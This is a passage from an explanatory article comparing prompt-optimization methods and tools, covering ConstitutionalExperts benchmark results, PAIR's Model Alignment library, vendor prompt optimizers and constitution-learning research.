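where Q is the prompt's estimated score so far, N is the number of examples it has been tested on, and c controls how much the program explores. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so the program doesn't give up on one after a little bad luck.

Pryzant and colleagues compared the bandit with dividing the tests equally. With a budget of 25 evaluations per prompt, the bandit led to an F1 score of 0.83 on jailbreak detection, against 0.77 for equal division. At that budget, testing 18 candidates would take 450 calls instead of 1,800.

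Small validation sets make the choice of prompt noisy. If a prompt's true accuracy is 85%, its measured accuracy on 100 examples has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. The best-scoring of 18 similar candidates may therefore win mostly by luck, and its validation score will tend to overstate its true accuracy.

### Results on six datasets

Petridis and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. Two contain messages that people wrote to get past toxicity classifiers, one with single comments (Parl-Single) and one with conversations (Parl-Multi). The other four are ETHOS, OpenAI's moderation dataset, political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Liar), and Arabic tweets labelled for sarcasm.

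Besides ProTeGi, they compared it with PromptBreeder (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, *Promptbreeder*, 2023). PromptBreeder keeps a population of prompts, compares two at a time, and replaces the loser with an altered copy of the winner. It also alters the instructions for changing prompts. The simpler alternatives included a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples, and a few-shot prompt with eight. Only LoRA tuning trained any weights, and it trains a small added set while leaving the model's original weights unchanged.

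The scoring model was text-bison and the optimizer was the stronger text-unicorn, both from Google's PaLM 2 family. The table gives F1 scores, with each of the three optimizers' scores averaged over three runs. The last column is the simple mean of the scores on the six datasets.

| Method | Parl-Single | Parl-Multi | OpenAI | ETHOS | Liar | Sarcasm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstitutionalExperts, clustered | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.748 |
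| ConstitutionalExperts, one prompt | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.733 |
| ProTeGi | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.667 |
| PromptBreeder | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.498 |
| Few-shot | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.662 |
| Zero-shot | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.532 |
| LoRA tuning | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.788 |

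The paper's main result is an average F1 improvement of 10.9% (p = 0.016). This figure matches the clustered version's average relative gain across the six datasets, measured against the better of ProTeGi and PromptBreeder on each. The average absolute gain is about 0.06. Parl-Multi, with a relative gain of 37%, raises the average considerably; the other five datasets average 5.8%.

The p-value comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two methods across the datasets. If one method wins on all six, the one-sided p-value is 1/64, or 0.016, however small the wins are. The result is good evidence that the method was consistently better in this setup, but it doesn't make the size of the gain more certain.

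The baselines weren't especially strong either. ProTeGi barely beat a prompt containing eight examples, and PromptBreeder did worse on average than asking the question with no examples. One of PromptBreeder's best prompts, for the OpenAI dataset, began with advice about saying "Google or hey Apple" to a device. ProTeGi had also done much better in Pryzant and colleagues' original tests, with an F1 score of 0.88 on sarcasm compared with 0.63 here. Those tests used GPT-3.5, a sample of 150 test examples, and a prompt that included two worked examples, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the ranking of these methods could change with the setup.

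### What changes with a stronger model

In the paper's appendix, Petridis and colleagues repeat most of the tests with text-unicorn as the scoring model too. These are the mean F1 scores across the six datasets:

| Method | text-bison scores | text-unicorn scores |
|---|---|---|
| ConstitutionalExperts, one prompt | 0.733 | 0.787 |
| ConstitutionalExperts, clustered | 0.748 | 0.780 |
| ProTeGi | 0.667 | 0.758 |
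| Few-shot | 0.662 | 0.730 |
| Zero-shot | 0.532 | 0.695 |

Without clustering, ConstitutionalExperts' lead over ProTeGi falls from about 0.07 to 0.03. All of the remaining lead comes from Parl-Multi, where ConstitutionalExperts scores 0.84 and ProTeGi 0.65. On the other five datasets, ProTeGi is very slightly ahead on average. The advantage over a zero-shot prompt also falls, from 0.20 to 0.09, because the stronger model needs less explanation of the task.

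Clustering helped a little with the weaker scoring model but not with the stronger one, where it improved two datasets, left two unchanged and made two worse, including a drop from 0.84 to 0.78 on Parl-Multi. One possible reason is that the clusters were hardly distinct. The researchers measured their separation with silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are near zero when examples are about as close to a neighbouring cluster as to their own. The sarcasm dataset scored 0.203, and the others no more than 0.059. Dividing such data leaves fewer examples for developing each prompt, while the prompts still have to handle similar cases. The library's documented workflow doesn't include clustering, and this therefore looks like a small loss, particularly for developers using a strong model.

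The clustered version beat LoRA on four datasets, though by only 0.01 on two of them, and Petridis and colleagues conclude that an interpretable prompt doesn't have to perform worse than tuning. LoRA had the higher mean, however, because it won by 0.24 and 0.17 on the two Parl datasets. Those datasets contain messages written to fool a classifier, so the result fits Google's advice that tuning holds up better against hostile inputs.

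These scores come from models that Google offered in January 2024, and later models may narrow the differences further. In Cui and colleagues' tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a related method that learns rules from errors averaged 85.6% accuracy, the same as putting 20 varied examples in the prompt. It did better on ETHOS (88.1% against 85.4%), where a few rules could capture how the annotators separated profanity from hate speech. A developer can try a few-shot prompt first and read its mistakes. `Labeler` is more likely to help if many of them involve the same distinction.

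## Who has taken it up, and what else does the job now

Google added a "refine prompt" feature to Vertex AI Studio, the website where its cloud customers write and test prompts, and says it based the feature on the library's direct workflow. This is the clearest case of adoption, and it reaches people who have never installed the library.

### "Refine prompt" in Google's cloud

After running a prompt, the user types what the model should do differently, and Gemini rewrites the prompt. The user can accept the draft and run it immediately, or change the feedback and get another draft. Like the direct workflow, the feature produces a new prompt but no list of principles.

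The feature still exists under a new product name. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Use AI-powered prompt writing tools* still called the product Vertex AI Studio. By December, Google Cloud was giving the same steps for "Agent Studio". Instead of writing a comment, users can pick from four ready-made ones for shorter, longer, more professional or more casual answers. None of these includes a condition, so a user who wants short answers to simple questions and long answers to hard ones still has to type that.

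Users can also type `/prompt -refine` followed by their feedback, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Studio capabilities*. They can undo the change or compare several prompts side by side, and an `/evaluate` command gives metrics for the last prompt and response. These features make a revision easier to check than in the library, though metrics for one response can't replace testing on held-out inputs.

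Google Cloud doesn't mention Model Alignment in either set of instructions, so it's unclear how much of the library's method the button still uses. Google Cloud doesn't give usage figures either.

### The public repository

Few people seem to have noticed the code itself. In December 2025, PAIR's list of GitHub repositories appears to have shown Model Alignment with 29 stars (bookmarks from other users), nine forks (copies made by other users) and no open issues. Two other PAIR tools are useful for comparison: the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), which helps people analyse machine-learning models, and LLM Comparator, which shows the answers of different language models side by side.

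| Project | Stars, December 2025 | Stars, August 2026 | Archived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | about 3,600 | about 3,700 | No |
| LLM Comparator | 502 | 527 | Yes, by March 2026 |
| Model Alignment | 29 | no figure | No notice in April 2026 |

LIT works with many kinds of model, so it has a wider audience than Model Alignment. LLM Comparator is a fairer comparison because it also serves developers who build on language models. It had about 17 times as many stars as Model Alignment, but PAIR had still archived its repository by March 2026, making it read-only.

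PAIR hasn't visibly archived Model Alignment, but there is little sign of active work on it. The repository had only four commits (saved sets of changes) in April 2026, though that number may understate the work, because a team can write code elsewhere and publish it in a few large batches. The release history is stronger evidence, because as of June 2026 PAIR had released nothing in the 20 months since version 0.2. The December 2025 list gives 30 October 2025 as the repository's last update, but no new version followed.

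Google's guide is also out of date. In August 2026 it still directed readers to a notebook for Gemma 2, a generation of models from 2024, and used the name Vertex AI Studio. A developer who installs the library now should expect to change model names, and may have to write a new model helper if Google's API has changed since 2024. This is probably manageable, because the PAIR package is only 38.9 kB, small enough for a team to read it all and keep its own copy.

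It is harder to tell who uses the code outside Google. The library's documentation lists no outside companies or projects, and its PyPI page has no download count. Stars and forks are a poor substitute, because people can install the package without leaving a public trace, or star the repository and never run it. Citations of ConstitutionMaker don't show use either, since researchers can discuss the idea without using the software. Public adoption looks small, but private use could be larger.

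### Prompt tools from the model companies

Developers have other ways to improve a prompt, some of which need no feedback. Google Cloud offers a "zero-shot optimizer" that quickly rewrites a prompt or system instruction. According to Google's *Vertex AI Prompt Optimizer*, this tool uses established best practices to improve the prompt's clarity and structure, and can also write a prompt from a description of the goal. Google Cloud recommends its prompt optimizer for moving existing prompts to a different model.

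General advice like this can fix a muddled prompt, but it can't supply a preference the developer hasn't expressed. For example, it wouldn't specifically lead an optimizer to add creative uses to PAIR's scissors prompt.

OpenAI had a closer equivalent. Its *Prompt optimizer* describes a chat tool that rewrites a prompt according to best practices, and a second version that works from a dataset. For the second version, the developer collected at least three answers and gave each a human annotation or a result from a grader, which automatically checks some property of the answer. Annotations could include "Good" or "Bad" ratings and written critiques. The optimizer used all of this to produce a new prompt, which the developer could test and optimise again.

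This is similar to giving kudos and critiques in PAIR's library, except that the optimizer considered several answers together, while `AlignableSingleRun` takes one comment on one answer at a time. Showing a model the complaint alongside other examples could help it avoid an over-specific rule, such as the one that made VacationBot ask only about budget. OpenAI gives no accuracy figures for the tool. It says optimised prompts are generally better but can do worse on specific inputs, and tells developers to review the prompts before using them.

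But OpenAI is withdrawing the dataset version along with Evals, its platform for testing prompts. It announced the decision in its retirement schedule on 3 June 2026 and set the shutdown for 30 November. It recommended that customers move to Promptfoo, another prompt-testing tool. The notice doesn't cover the chat version.

OpenAI is also ending self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never used it lost access in May 2026, and the remaining active customers can't start new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Developers who depend on OpenAI's models will have to rely more on prompts and separate checks, or tune a model from somewhere else.

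Anthropic's prompt improver required only a prompt template, though Anthropic recommended adding feedback, such as "summaries are too basic for expert audiences", and examples of ideal answers. The tool found any examples already in the prompt, reorganised the text into labelled sections, added instructions to reason step by step, and rewrote the examples to show that reasoning. Anthropic warned that the new prompts led to longer, slower answers.

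When Anthropic launched its prompt improver, Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Tool to Help You Write Better Prompts for Claude* reported that it increased accuracy by 30% on a classification task and followed word limits perfectly in a summarising test. If accuracy started at 50%, a 30% increase could mean a rise to 65%, or to 80% if the figure refers to percentage points. The gain would probably be smaller today, because much of the improver's work was adding instructions to reason, and Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, already reasons before answering by default.

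The improver was part of Workbench, Anthropic's website for developing prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* announced that a new "playground" had replaced Workbench. The playground doesn't save a history of prompts or evaluate them, according to Anthropic's help page. Developers had also been able to call the improver from their own software through the experimental `improve_prompt` endpoint, which accepted plain-language feedback. Claude Marketplaces' *All issues*, a third-party newsletter, reports that Anthropic's three experimental prompt-engineering endpoints now return errors, and that anyone who missed the export deadline lost their saved prompts and tests.

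According to the newsletter, developers can reproduce each endpoint with an ordinary request containing a meta-prompt, which is a prompt that asks a model to write or revise another prompt. They can reproduce the library's direct workflow the same way, by pasting the prompt, the answer and the complaint into any strong model and asking for a revision. They lose very little by doing this for a single prompt. The principle workflow is harder to copy because the model also has to keep the list of principles up to date.

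### Open-source optimizers

LangMem, an open-source package from LangChain, also rewrites prompts based on written feedback. The developer supplies a starting prompt and one or more conversations, each with a comment such as "Need better organization and concrete examples". In one mode, the optimizer runs up to three rounds of reflection before returning a new prompt. LangMem accepts whole conversations, so it suits chatbots better than `AlignableSingleRun` does.

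Other optimizers use a score instead of a comment. Comet's *Opik Agent Optimizer API Reference* lists several, including GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto). They all take the same inputs, which are a prompt, a dataset and a metric (a function that scores each answer), so a developer can switch from GEPA to another method without rewriting much code.

This setup resembles PAIR's `Labeler` but isn't limited to classification. A metric could check that an answer is valid code, for instance, or that it stays under 100 words. Metrics for matters of taste are harder to write. There is no simple test for "at least one creative use", so the developer would need people or another model to judge each answer, and would then have to check those judgments. PAIR's interactive workflow lets the developer start with a single complaint instead.

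| Tool | What the developer supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Model Alignment, principle workflow | A prompt and comments on its answers | A list of principles and a new prompt |
| Agent Studio, "refine prompt" | A prompt and a comment on its answer | A new prompt |
| Google's zero-shot optimizer | A prompt or system instruction | A new prompt |
| OpenAI's dataset version (being withdrawn) | A prompt and at least three answers with ratings, critiques or grader results | A new prompt |
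| Anthropic's prompt improver (apparently withdrawn) | A template, ideally with feedback and examples | A longer template with reasoning instructions |
| LangMem | A prompt and conversations with comments | A new prompt |
| GEPA in Comet's software | A prompt, a dataset and a metric | A new prompt |

People can read any of these prompts, but only PAIR's principle workflow keeps the rules as a separate list.

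### Principles from choices and reasons

Some teams have neither comments nor labels, but do have records of which of two answers people preferred. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns such records into a constitution. Anthropic's original method began with principles and had a model use them to choose between answers. The inverse method begins with the choices and looks for principles that would lead a model to make the same ones. In symbols, it tries to find the constitution c that maximises

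agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

p_o is the set of original preferences, p_M(c) is the set of choices model M makes when it follows c, and n is the maximum number of principles. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets match. Random guessing would match about half the time, so a constitution with 55% agreement explains very little.

The procedure first has an LLM propose principles that could explain the choices. It then groups similar proposals with an embedding model and keeps one from each group. Finally, it tests how well the remaining principles reproduce the original choices and discards those that do badly. `Labeler`, by contrast, repeatedly edits a prompt in response to new errors.

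A principle can pass this test without being a good rule. If people usually chose the longer answer, "prefer longer answers" would predict their choices well. *Inverse Constitutional AI* treats this as a benefit, because the constitution can expose biases in a dataset. Before putting the principles in a prompt, a developer needs to remove any that describe a bias.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) points to a deeper problem, that several different reasons can explain the same choice. In one example, a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both candidate answers politely ask for clarification, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator thought the other answer was dismissive, partly because it asked the user to rephrase the question "in English", but a model might conclude that people want more detail.

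The same problem could affect ConstitutionMaker's suggested reasons, which participants nearly always used when they praised an answer. Asking people to write their own sentence before they see any suggestions would be an easy safeguard.

In Grounded Constitutional AI, Bell and colleagues' method, an LLM rephrases each reason that annotators wrote for their choices as one or more general principles. The program then groups similar principles. The researchers set a threshold for how similar a group's members must be instead of fixing the number of groups in advance, as k-means requires, because too many groups would leave duplicates and too few would combine unrelated principles. An LLM then summarises the most central principles in each group, and the program keeps the summaries that best predict people's preferences.

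The researchers also wanted principles about problems that rarely come up in ordinary use. Annotators who compare answers from a well-behaved model have little reason to mention privacy or dangerous advice. Bell and colleagues examined the reasons given in one dataset, HelpSteer2, and found that people mostly cared about direct and helpful answers. Tone, fairness and safety came up much more often in PRISM, a survey that asked people, before they talked to any model, what principles AI should follow. The method therefore takes a second set of principles from the survey and groups them in a way meant to keep different sets of values represented.

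Developers who use PAIR's library face the same gap. If they comment only on answers they have seen, their constitution will miss rare but serious faults that didn't appear in those answers. They can fill some of the gap by writing principles by hand, which the library allows, and by asking colleagues or users what the product should never do.

People strongly preferred the constitution from Grounded Constitutional AI to one from the inverse method, both for their own use and for governing AI more widely. They also rated it as more coherent, more pluralistic and better grounded morally. But the new constitution drew on both the written reasons and the survey, so this comparison alone can't show how much the reasons contributed. When the researchers aligned a model to each constitution, the two models did about equally well on benchmarks, but answers from the one with the preferred constitution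 emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.
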